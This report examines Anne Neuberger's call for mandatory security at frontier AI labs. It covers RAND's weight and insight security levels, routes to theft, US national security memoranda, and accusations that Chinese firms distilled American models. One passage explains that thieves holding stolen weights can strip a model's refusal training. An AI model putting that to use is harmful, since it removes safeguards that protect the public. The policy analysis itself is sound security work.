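# Anne Neuberger on protecting frontier AI models and labs from theft and espionage

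## Who Anne Neuberger is and what stealing an AI model means

Anne Neuberger, a former White House adviser on cybersecurity, believes that the companies training the most capable AI models could do much more to protect them from hostile states, and should be required to. She said so directly in a December 2026 remark, which *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays from the Financial Times. She also believes that government and industry must do this work together, a view reflected in the jobs she has held.

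Neuberger held senior posts at the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) for more than a decade. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive US government systems. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with legitimate access to the agency's networks, gave journalists many of its secret documents. Firewalls do little to prevent this kind of insider leak. In response, the agency made Neuberger its first chief risk officer. According to *Anne Neuberger*, a biography from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, she built the agency's risk management program and guided the repair of its partnerships with companies and foreign allies.

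She was also the civilian deputy director of the NSA's global intelligence operations, which employed more than 19,000 people. (A shorter biography, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anne Neuberger*, describes her as leading them.) She founded the agency's Cybersecurity Directorate, which had 4,000 people and included the NSA's first unclassified organization for sharing threat information with the private sector. She has therefore worked with people who collect other countries' secrets and people who protect American ones.

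Neuberger was deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology from 2021 to 2025. According to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), she oversaw the US response to the most significant cyber incidents. She was in office when President Biden issued the National Security Memorandum on AI in October 2024.

Neuberger is now a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. She advised the firm part-time from the summer of 2025 and joined full time in 2026 as its first head of global affairs, according to Axios' *Anne Neuberger joins a16z to lead global affairs*. The firm's founders backed Donald Trump in 2024, and Axios describes an AI executive order that Neuberger worked on as their apparent breaking point with Biden. She implied to Axios that she had her own doubts about the order, because it dwelt on AI's risks and left out the benefits. So although she wants security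 requirements for AI companies, she is probably not asking for AI regulation in general.

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun hiring people from US intelligence, Neuberger's former field, to counter state espionage, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Constantin quotes the chief executive of Strider, a private intelligence company, as saying that foreign spies target big technology firms "in the same way" as they target countries.

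### What there is to steal

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The obvious target for a thief is a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without its developer. RAND, a research organization with long ties to US national security work, focused on weights in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model: the computing, the data and the engineers' refinements. A lab can also defend weights by keeping them on a small number of machines behind interfaces that resist copying, since a frontier model's weights take up terabytes and few uses of the model require reading the whole file.

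Algorithmic insights, the know-how for building and training models, are harder to protect because they sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) count among these insights new model designs, training methods, ways of improving a model after its main training, and techniques for running it cheaply. They note that about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing that language models needed for a given level of performance. Participants in their workshop thought that even an insight as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could be small enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

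Training data matters less as a target. RAND points out that labs often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they never had exclusive control of much of it. This does not apply to the methods for cleaning and selecting data, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues class as insights.

A foreign government can often find a way to open an account to use a released model, but it has to steal an unreleased one or build its own. The unpublished findings that labs make with their models can be just as sensitive. On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Faisal adds that an adversary could steal the same discoveries or make them through its own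 research.

### Why a copy is worth more than access

When someone uses a chatbot, their questions go to the developer's computers, and the developer can refuse to answer, keep a record, or close the account. Someone who has the model's weights can run it on their own machines, without the developer seeing the questions.

The thief also avoids the cost of training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run stolen weights, an attacker also needs only the model's architecture (the structure fixed before training starts) and computing power. The attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. In 2024, RAND priced the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). At that rate, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would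 pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of use. The costs of training and of running models have both changed since, but training is still the big fixed cost.

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group working toward the highest level of lab security, argued in a May 2025 talk (Thiergart 2025, *Security*) that the harm to safety is greater than the lost investment. Developers give a model extra training before release so that it refuses dangerous requests, and a thief with the weights can remove that training. Nobody then controls who uses the model or for what, and the model can't be recalled. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, possibly two, of a model that was then among the best. The press reports it cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

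Stolen weights give a thief one model as it was on the day of the theft, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. An adversary who had obtained it before publication could have made each of its own later models much more usable. They add that a training recipe is worth little to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, though such a thief might sell it to someone who has them. The weights are plainly more useful to a criminal gang, but I would not assume the same for a state with its own AI industry, and neither should a lab deciding what to guard.

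### Four ways in

RAND lists 38 methods of getting a model's weights, in nine categories. Most involve network intrusion, insiders, or physical and supply-chain access. Distillation is different enough to need separate treatment. RAND warns that spending on defenses against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, since each kind can be an independent path to the weights.

In a network intrusion, an outside attacker gets in through a software flaw or with stolen credentials. RAND's examples include Operation Aurora, which took trade secrets from Google and other leading American companies. States have an edge because they can stockpile flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. Public cases are a poor guide to how often intrusions happen. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never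 become public.

Insiders already have access. They may act for themselves, or a foreign service may have bribed them, threatened them or helped them get the job. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design, a theft of know-how rather than weights. The experts RAND consulted disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

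Physical and supply-chain attacks go through the data center or through a company the lab depends on for equipment, code or services. RAND recommends that a lab that wants to stop serious criminals monitor and secure its whole supply chain, including air conditioners.

In distillation, someone puts a great many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains another model on them to imitate it. This doesn't require stealing the weights, so a lab could secure them completely and still be open to distillation as long as outsiders could query the model. The defenses are to watch for suspicious queries and limit how many one account can make. Distillation is also an everyday engineering technique, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list among the ways to make a model cheaper to run. Unlike copying weights off a lab's servers, which is clearly wrongful, distillation may or may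 not be, depending on whose model it was and on what terms they offered it.

### The five RAND security levels

RAND's 2024 report grades a lab's defenses by the strongest attack they are likely to stop.

| Level | Attack it is meant to stop | Who that covers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional, opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Many individual professionals, and capable groups when the target is a low priority |
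| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organizations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, including operations that top states can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

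The top two levels cover different kinds of operation, and the same country can mount both. A lab at SL4 might withstand China's routine efforts but still lose its weights if Beijing made stealing them a priority. The levels don't address insiders until SL3, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a lab at SL2.

The requirements rise steeply with each level. SL2 is mostly good industry practice, applied consistently. At SL3, a lab has to assume that attackers already have access or abilities it does not expect, so it limits how many people can reach the weights and puts two independent layers of security around them. SL4 requires four layers, and the lab stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. SL5 requires eight, and all weights except the copies in production use sit on a network with no outside connection. In 2024, RAND considered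 SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. It defined SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

RAND built the scale from published sources and interviews with some 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. In the acknowledgments, it thanks Neuberger, who was then at the White House, among those who contributed insights and ideas, but it does not identify her contribution. RAND also states that not every expert supports every recommendation and conclusion, and that the views are not necessarily those of the experts' institutions, including the US government. Opinions did differ on the upper levels, from the belief that SL3 measures would stop anyone to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The acknowledgment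 shows that RAND consulted Neuberger, but it would be wrong to cite the five levels as her own standard.

The scale was still the common measure in December 2026, when the Financial Times reported assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to Mehta. Faisal reports that Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. Thiergart gave a similar informal estimate in May 2025, saying that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that the most advanced perhaps had some SL4 measures.

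### Extending the scale to know-how

The 2024 levels cover only weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel set for algorithmic insights, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. They drew on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts, and identified 44 methods of attack. Many of these have little to do with hacking. For example, an employee can leak an insight by saying too much at a conference.

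Their main remedy is compartmentalization, dividing information, people and systems so that few individuals know the whole of anything important. The first two levels require little beyond ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal data classification and a program against insider threats. From the fourth level on, the measures affect how researchers live and work, and include government-standard vetting, shielded facilities, and limits on travel and communication. Labs may be unable to implement some of these without government help.

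A lab can aim at different levels for different assets. For example, it might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. But the insight levels build on the weight levels rather than replace them, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

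## What Neuberger has said about securing AI labs

Neuberger made her most direct statement about the labs in a Financial Times report of December 4, 2026. She said that they could do much more about security and "should frankly be required to do a lot more", as Mehta quotes her. According to Faisal, her reason is that the labs' spending on cybersecurity does not match what they say about risk. She seems to think that a company that warns the public about its own models should guard them accordingly.

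Most of her other public remarks on AI and security are about topics such as how spies and soldiers should use AI or how to protect pipelines, so they offer only indirect evidence of her position on labs.

### The ratings behind her remark

The Financial Times story was based on the security reviews that rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which is too low to stop skilled government hackers. The newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter.

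Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House on the National Security Council staff and has researched how well both companies protect themselves, gave a similar judgment under her own name. She told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what a lab needs against a country like China. She thinks stronger security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and letting fewer employees see sensitive material. Mehta notes this could slow the labs' work on their models.

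The ratings warrant caution because the two sources are anonymous, Reuters could not verify the report, and Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without seeing its internal systems. An outside assessor can miss weaknesses as well as undisclosed defenses.

But Anthropic does not claim to be safe from hostile states. According to Faisal, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that its security is not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It counted two threats as "out of scope" for the safeguards it has now: sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who combine software flaws that nobody else has discovered. The company also said that its competitors had not reached the necessary standard either, and that it was spending heavily to get there. So Neuberger's complaint about Anthropic holds up whether or not RAND got the exact level right. The case against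 OpenAI depends more on Rosen and the unnamed sources.

### Her earlier remarks on AI

In January 2025, the month she left the White House, Neuberger published *Spy vs. AI*, an essay on intelligence work, in Foreign Affairs. In its opening, she urges the United States to be first to benefit from AI, first to protect itself from enemies who might use it for ill, and first to use it in line with democratic laws and values. The protection she means there is against adversaries' use of AI, for example to uncover American intelligence operations, not against their acquiring it.

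She came closer to that question on January 30, in an interview for PBS's *What Does China's DeepSeek AI Mean For U.S. National Security?* (2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model that was much cheaper to run than its American rivals. Neuberger said some people believed that DeepSeek had used American models to generate "high value data" for training its own, a practice called distillation. She concluded that American AI policy should include protecting high-value data sets. In this case, a rival might take a model's answers from an American lab, rather than its weights.

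In the same interview she spoke of protecting "sensitive A.I. models". Her examples were models that might one day control large numbers of unmanned drones and ships in a conflict, so she was talking about military systems rather than about securing OpenAI.

Her interviewer, Walter Isaacson, also asked whether the United States should regulate open and closed models. (Anyone can download an open model's weights, while the developer of a closed model keeps them secret.) She answered that regulating them "becomes a whack-a-mole", because something else pops up whenever the government regulates one thing. She said America would win by having the best technology and the cheapest to run. But she did see a danger that open models could help the kind of criminals who had locked up American hospitals' computers for ransom while she was in office.

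About two weeks later, at the Munich Security Conference, she said in The Record's *Anne Neuberger on AI* that the United States was sometimes far more ready to use advanced technology for its own security missions than to defend against others' use of it. The government would often have to partner with the private sector on defense, she said, because companies make the technology and own much of what needs protecting. She wanted government to try new policies sooner and revise them as it learned, instead of deliberating for so long. She did not discuss the security of the labs.

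Frontier labs are a main subject of *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley*, an essay Neuberger wrote in March 2026 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank on whose board she sits. Anthropic and the Pentagon had quarreled over limits on the military's use of AI, and she argued that Anthropic had overreached by asking for restrictions beyond those in law. She wrote that only the government is responsible for keeping Americans secure and that a company has "zero accountability for protecting the nation", so a company that thinks the law is inadequate should try to persuade Congress to change it.

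She also thought that the labs lacked the government's understanding of classified threat intelligence, and that the government lacked the labs' understanding of the peculiar ways AI fails, such as sycophancy, where a model shifts its answers to please the user. She proposed a lasting partnership in which labs would inform the government's rules without making its decisions.

The essay is about how the government uses AI and does not discuss theft, but its principle also applies to securing labs. If a lab is not accountable for national security, it has little reason to buy more protection than its own business needs, so someone who is accountable may have to set the standard. Neuberger did not draw that conclusion in the essay. A lab could also use the principle to argue that, if security is the government's responsibility, the government should pay for it.

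Two podcasts from later in 2026 fit the same pattern, judging by their published summaries. In May, she discussed how companies and government should share the burden of security, and how regulators could update existing rules to cover AI without new legislation, according to The Chuck Toddcast's *Interview Only w/ Miriam Vogel & Anne Neuberger* (2026). After she became a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, she said that government and industry needed to manage AI's risks together, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *What Winning the AI Race Really Means*. The Council lists three priorities of hers for the years ahead: sturdier digital infrastructure, a path for workers in an AI economy, and new military doctrine on autonomous weapons. Protecting the labs is not on the list, so her December remark may reflect a newer concern, or simply a reporter's question.

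### What she asked of pipelines and telecoms

In a16z's podcast *Cyber Resilience in an AI World*, recorded while she was still an adviser to the firm, Neuberger explained in more detail how she thinks government should deal with private companies' security. Her examples come from pipelines, telephone companies, hospitals and banks.

In May 2021, a ransomware attack led to the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel up the East Coast, for almost a week. The Biden administration then set the first minimum cybersecurity requirements for pipelines. Some months later, as Russia prepared to invade Ukraine, Biden asked Neuberger how likely Russian cyberattacks on the United States were. She said the administration had no real answer because, outside the pipeline sector, it could not see what minimum level of security companies were required to meet. She therefore valued mandates both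 for making companies improve their security and for letting the government see how secure they were.

Chief executives often objected to the cost, telling her that they were up against a foreign government, so their own government should pay. Neuberger replied that a company is responsible for some amount of security in its own network, and that what lies "above and beyond that could be the government". She called cost a root of the country's cybersecurity policy failures.

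Her telecoms example is closer to the problem of AI labs because it involves Chinese espionage. In the Salt Typhoon operation, Chinese hackers broke into many large American telecom companies and stayed inside some of them for years. They could collect conversations at will and locate people by the nearest cell tower. When the government wanted the companies to share information with each other, several worried that this would break antitrust law. Neuberger asked lawyers at the National Security Council and the Justice Department, who concluded that there was no antitrust problem because the companies compete on their products, not their cybersecurity. She then had the Justice Department tell the chief executives this in person.

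Neuberger said that banks had already spent 10 or 15 years building up extensive information sharing with each other, under a rule that anyone who leaked a competitor's troubles even once was excluded.

Neuberger also discussed insider threats. Companies have long used software that alerts an administrator to investigate when an employee looks at unusual data. She thinks AI has made attacks too fast for that, and that the software should now lock the account before anyone investigates, even though this will sometimes interrupt innocent people's work. In a lab, those interruptions could be frequent because researchers constantly start new projects and need new data.

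### Putting the argument together

Together, Neuberger's views make a fairly complete argument for regulating AI labs' security, but only two steps in that argument come from what she has said about lab security.

| Step | What she was talking about |
|---|---|
| The labs' spending on security does not match their own talk of risk | The security of AI labs |
| Government should require the labs to do more | The security of AI labs |
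| Government, not a company, is responsible for the nation's security | AI labs, in a dispute about military use |
| Labs lack classified intelligence about threats | AI labs, in a dispute about military use |
| Without minimum requirements, government cannot tell how secure companies are | Pipelines and other infrastructure |
| A company pays for a basic level of security, and government may help beyond it | Infrastructure companies |
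| Companies should share what they learn about attacks | Telecoms, banks and other companies |
| Labs should have the same minimum rules, division of costs and sharing | Inferred |

The point about visibility applies well to AI labs. Anthropic and the Financial Times' sources disagree about the value of RAND's assessment, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right. Such disputes would be much narrower if the law required labs to admit a qualified tester and report the results.

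Neuberger's measure of success for infrastructure does not suit AI labs. On the podcast, she suggested that a critical power, water or pipeline company should be able to recover from an attack within four to six hours. A lab might well get its servers running again in that time, but it could not take back weights that China had stolen. A standard for labs would have to concentrate on preventing theft and noticing it early. Neuberger favors having AI agents continuously attack a company's network to find the ways in, which she says AI has made affordable. That would help a lab too, though it would do little about a researcher bribed by a foreign intelligence service.

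In another respect, the case for a mandate is stronger for labs than for pipelines. When a pipeline stops, the owner loses money immediately and the stoppage is publicly known. A lab whose weights are stolen still has the original and can keep selling access, perhaps without ever learning of the theft. Much of the harm falls on other people, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to others, which is a standard reason for regulating them.

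### Open models and her firm's investments

The demand for security rules at labs need not conflict with the earlier description of model regulation as a game of whack-a-mole, because the two concern different kinds of rule. A security requirement would apply to a few well-known companies with offices in the United States, and to models they have chosen to keep secret. The whack-a-mole objection applies much more strongly to a rule against open models, which would have to reach anyone who might publish one, including developers in China.

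Guarding a model at great expense achieves very little if a competitor may lawfully publish one that is just as good, so it is worthwhile only while the best closed models stay ahead of the open ones. Neuberger probably thinks they will stay far enough ahead to matter. According to the Chuck Toddcast's summary, she puts Chinese models about six months behind and expects advantages in AI to last months rather than years. On that view, a theft could erase the whole American lead at once.

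Neuberger's criticism also appears to be in tension with her job at Andreessen Horowitz, which has held shares in OpenAI since at least 2023. It is less clear whether the firm also has a stake in Anthropic. Mehta and Faisal both introduce her by her old White House title, so their readers would not learn that she works for an investor in one of the companies she was criticizing.

It is hard to say which way that interest pushes her. Security mandates would cost OpenAI money and perhaps slow it down, so in the short run she was arguing against her firm's interest. But a shareholder in OpenAI also loses if China copies its best model. Andreessen Horowitz also invests in security businesses, which would gain customers from a mandate. Sam Jones, who appeared with Neuberger on the firm's podcast, runs Method Security, which builds AI systems for attacking and defending networks. A rule that covered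 only closed models would exempt companies that publish theirs.

Neuberger's record is a better guide to her position than her employer's portfolio. She defended minimum requirements for pipelines years before she had any connection to the firm, and her remark about labs is consistent with that. The remark goes further than White House policy on labs during her time there, since the October 2024 memorandum relied on their voluntary cooperation. The OpenAI shares are still relevant when weighing what she says about OpenAI.

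### What she has not specified

Neuberger has not said which security level the law should require. "A lot more" could mean finishing SL3, which Rosen considers too low, or reaching SL5, which RAND thought impossible in 2024. In Munich she advised starting with something good enough and continuing to review it, which suggests that she would begin with a modest minimum and raise it, but she was speaking about policy in general.

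Neuberger has not named a regulator for AI lab security either. The Transportation Security Administration already regulated pipelines and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already regulated telecoms, but AI labs have no obvious equivalent. During the Salt Typhoon response, Neuberger brought the FCC into meetings over the resistance of law enforcement agencies, partly because it knew the industry. On the Toddcast she discussed whether there should be an "FDA for AI models", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, but the summary does not give her answer. Her interest in updating existing rules would favor an agency that already has some authority, but it is not obvious which agency has authority over how a lab stores its weights.

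Neuberger's remarks on infrastructure would matter most in deciding who pays for a lab's security. If a company must cover ordinary threats and government may help with the rest, a natural place to draw the line on RAND's scale is just above SL3, where the defenses against states begin. A lab would pay for its own security up to SL3 and could ask for public help beyond it. Neuberger has not proposed this, and a taxpayer might reasonably ask why some of the world's most valuable private companies should not pay for all of it themselves.

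## What the October 2024 memorandum ordered for the AI sector

President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25), issued on October 24, 2024, set out how the government would protect AI companies from foreign spies. It is nearly 40 pages long, and much of it is about the government's own use of AI. A short part on the theft of American AI assigns several tasks to federal agencies but none to the labs.

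### The tasks Biden gave to agencies

Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that foreign states almost certainly want to obtain American AI advances and use them for their own security goals. He named four methods these rivals had already used to get American science: research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced cyber espionage. The first two can be legal, so a lab could lose know-how to a research partner or an investor without anyone breaking into its network. He also mentioned "gray-zone methods", such as requiring foreign companies to transfer technology or store data locally. He did not mention distillation, which has since drawn much of the government's public attention.

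| Task | Who must act | Deadline | What it means for a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review intelligence priorities so that they cover threats to US AI | National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | January 22, 2025 | No duty; perhaps better warnings later |
| Find weak points in the AI supply chain and list how foreign actors could exploit them | ODNI, with Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security | April 22, 2025, then ongoing | No duty; perhaps safer suppliers |
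| Give developers timely threat information | "Relevant" agencies, according to the White House fact sheet | None made public | Information |
| Publish unclassified guidance on AI vulnerabilities and good practice | Defense, Homeland Security, the FBI and the NSA, "where appropriate" | None | Advice it may ignore |
| Consider access to AI secrets when screening foreign investment | Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States | None | Closer scrutiny of some deals |

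The first task affects how much effort American intelligence agencies put into discovering Chinese operations against AI labs, because they put more effort into what the government ranks as a high priority. The memorandum's public text orders only a review and recommendations. But according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), a fact sheet from the same day, the memorandum made collecting intelligence on these operations "a top-tier intelligence priority".

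The promise of timely information also comes from the fact sheet, in which the White House said that Biden had directed agencies to give developers the cybersecurity and counterintelligence information they needed to keep their inventions secure. The closest passages in the memorandum's public section on foreign intelligence threats offer companies "appropriate Government assistance" when necessary but don't name an agency to provide it. The classified annex may contain a fuller order. An official in the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024) said the annex mainly addresses threats from adversaries. Either way, a lab could not look up which agency had to warn it, or how soon.

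The supply-chain task could help labs learn of threats they can't easily detect themselves. A lab can test the equipment it buys, but it probably can't discover that a foreign intelligence service has recruited someone at the factory, while ODNI might. However, Biden did not order ODNI to show its list to the labs.

Biden named insiders as a threat, but none of these tasks deals with them directly. Elsewhere in the memorandum, he told three departments to help bring foreign AI experts into the country quickly, with "all appropriate vetting". In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of comments on the memorandum from the think tank's researchers, Constanza Vidal Bustamante pointed out that the memorandum did not specify the details of this vetting, including whether it would also apply to people working at private companies.

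### Critical technical artifacts and foreign investors

Biden called the things most worth guarding "critical technical artifacts". He defined these as information, usually specific to one model or a group of related models, that would make the model's capabilities much cheaper to recreate, obtain or use if someone other than its developer had it. Under today's methods, this always includes model weights and sometimes includes training data and code.

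Janet Egan of CNAS welcomed the term because she thought it covered secrets beyond weights, such as algorithms. The definition only partly supports her. Code for a particular model fits it well, but a training technique that would improve any model is not specific to one model or family, and it may exist only in a researcher's head. Biden seems to have allowed for this, since his instruction on foreign investment lists training techniques and algorithmic improvements separately from the artifacts.

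That instruction went to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Biden told it to consider, "as appropriate", whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to these secrets. This provision is the most likely to hurt a lab, because the government can block a deal the lab wants. But the committee could already review such deals, and Biden only told it what to look for. The instruction also does not affect a lab that takes no foreign money.

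### What the labs were offered

Biden made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the government's main point of contact for companies that wanted their models tested. He gave the institute until April 22, 2025, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests were to look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the institute would share its findings with the developer.

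Testing a model's abilities is different from helping a lab keep out spies, because a model can pass every test while stored on a server that China has already broken into. The institute also had to write guidance for developers on safety and security, but most of the topics Biden listed concerned the misuse of models rather than their theft.

The White House chose this design knowingly. When a reporter on its press call asked whether the administration wanted to make companies' voluntary commitments binding, an official replied that discussions with Congress about AI regulation were continuing, but that the memorandum was about "making commitments ourselves as a government".

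### Whether outside experts thought it was enough

The four research organizations discussed below all supported the government taking on more of this work, but they were less sure that the government had the means or that the companies were ready.

CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* argued that it made little sense to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier models if China could steal them very cheaply. It quoted Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, as saying that the new counterintelligence priority would bring "more resources and more personnel". It still doubted that the AI industry as a whole was prepared, and gave the example of the chip designer Nvidia, from which criminals had stolen chip designs, source code and more than 71,000 employees' login details. A state could presumably do more than those criminals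 did.

Egan, of CNAS, thought data centers were unlikely to hold off sophisticated state attackers "without greater engagement from the national security community". Her colleague Michael Depp thought the supply-chain task received comparatively little attention. Egan's comment is more serious for the labs, because the memorandum promises engagement but doesn't specify how much or who will pay for it.

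CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published similar reactions. Emelia Probasco said that technology companies and the government need each other because the companies know far more about AI and the government knows more about foreign threats. Her colleague Colin Shea-Blymyer counted eight tasks, all due within a year, for which the AI Safety Institute was fully or partly responsible, and said that it lacked significant funding and staff. Companies that used the institute as their single point of contact could therefore have found it overworked.

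The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, was the most positive of the four. It praised the combination of intelligence review, supply-chain work and investment screening, and thought the memorandum avoided overregulation. It mainly asked the government to reassess the balance regularly as the technology and the threats changed. That is a reasonable test of a flexible policy, but outsiders would find it hard to apply here because most of the results would be secret.

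### Neuberger's part in it

There is no good public evidence that Neuberger drafted the memorandum or ran any part of it. CSIS does not mention her in its account. The two White House officials it names are Sullivan, who announced the memorandum, and Maher Bitar, who had described the coming document in June 2024. The two officials who briefed reporters on the press call were anonymous.

Neuberger may well have been involved in the memorandum. Her job covered emerging technology, and she belonged to the National Security Council staff, which had to carry out the intelligence review. Axios also credits her with work on an AI executive order, presumably the one from October 2023 in which Biden ordered the memorandum. These facts suggest she had a role but don't prove it. She also left in January 2025, the month of the first security deadline, so she had little time to carry anything out. There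 isn't enough evidence to treat the memorandum's voluntary approach as her own preference, or her later call for requirements as a change of mind.

### What became of the memorandum

Both dated tasks on foreign threats fell due after Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, the first only two days later. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS had warned in October that meeting any deadline after the inauguration would depend on the next administration. Neither the intelligence review nor the supply-chain list appears to be public, and the agencies would probably have classified both. Agencies also had to report their progress to the president by July 21, 2025, but Biden had not ordered them to publish those reports. Public information therefore does not show whether the agencies met the deadlines. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former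 officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

Trump moved early against Biden's regulation of advanced models, but he left this memorandum in place for more than a year. Meanwhile, in July 2025, his administration published its AI Action Plan, which *White House Rescinds Biden AI Plan, Unveils Trump's AI Action Initiatives* (Crouse, 2025) describes as a plan to make data centers easier to build by reducing regulation. The plan also had a security aim, "preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment", as quoted in Defense One's *China has 'deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns' to steal US AI models* (2026).

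On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, with his own. He did not need permission from Congress because presidents can generally revoke their predecessors' memoranda, as the Institute for Law & AI had explained. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". This complaint was about rules for the government's own use of AI, and Trump kept the idea of helping labs with security.

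His version of that help is actually more specific than Biden's public text. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The help may include:

- intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which friendly attackers test a company's AI
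- assistance with vetting staff
- research on security that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber protection for data centers
- technical support like that which military suppliers receive

The offer of vetting addresses the risk from insiders, which Biden had left unaddressed. The NSA, through its AI Security Center, is one of the agencies responsible, and it is better suited to stopping spies than an institute that tests models.

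The public text of Trump's memorandum omits other parts of Biden's approach, including the term "critical technical artifacts" and the instruction on foreign investment. The White House also directs intelligence agencies to study foreign AI that threatens the United States, whereas Biden had asked them to look for foreign operations against American AI. Trump's memorandum has a classified annex too, so it may keep more of Biden's approach than the public text shows.

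### Sharing intelligence about distillation

Since April 2026, the government has put much of its public effort into stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. Defense One reports that Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude model.

On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, issued a memorandum that accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Defense One, he acknowledged that the copies did not match the originals' performance, but said they could seem comparable on some tests at a fraction of the cost. He promised to share information with American labs, help them coordinate their defenses, develop best practices with them, and explore ways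 to hold the foreign companies accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the memorandum as saying that the information would cover the tactics and actors involved. This could help a lab recognize a pattern of fake accounts it had missed.

The promise to help labs coordinate raises the same antitrust worry that Neuberger encountered among telecom companies during Salt Typhoon. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that labs were sharing little information about distillation for this reason. The article argues that narrow sharing of security information would probably be legal, but that cautious company lawyers will slow it until the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014.

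Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought the April promises were reasonable and would make some difference, but that they resembled the ineffective measures the government had used through 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. He wanted tighter limits on exports of AI chips, which the memorandum did not mention. He has a point about incentives, because although better detection makes distillation harder, a Chinese company that fails can open new accounts and try again.

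In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published some of the promised information in an advisory that named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies considered distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and that leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged it without directing it. Moonshot alone allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.

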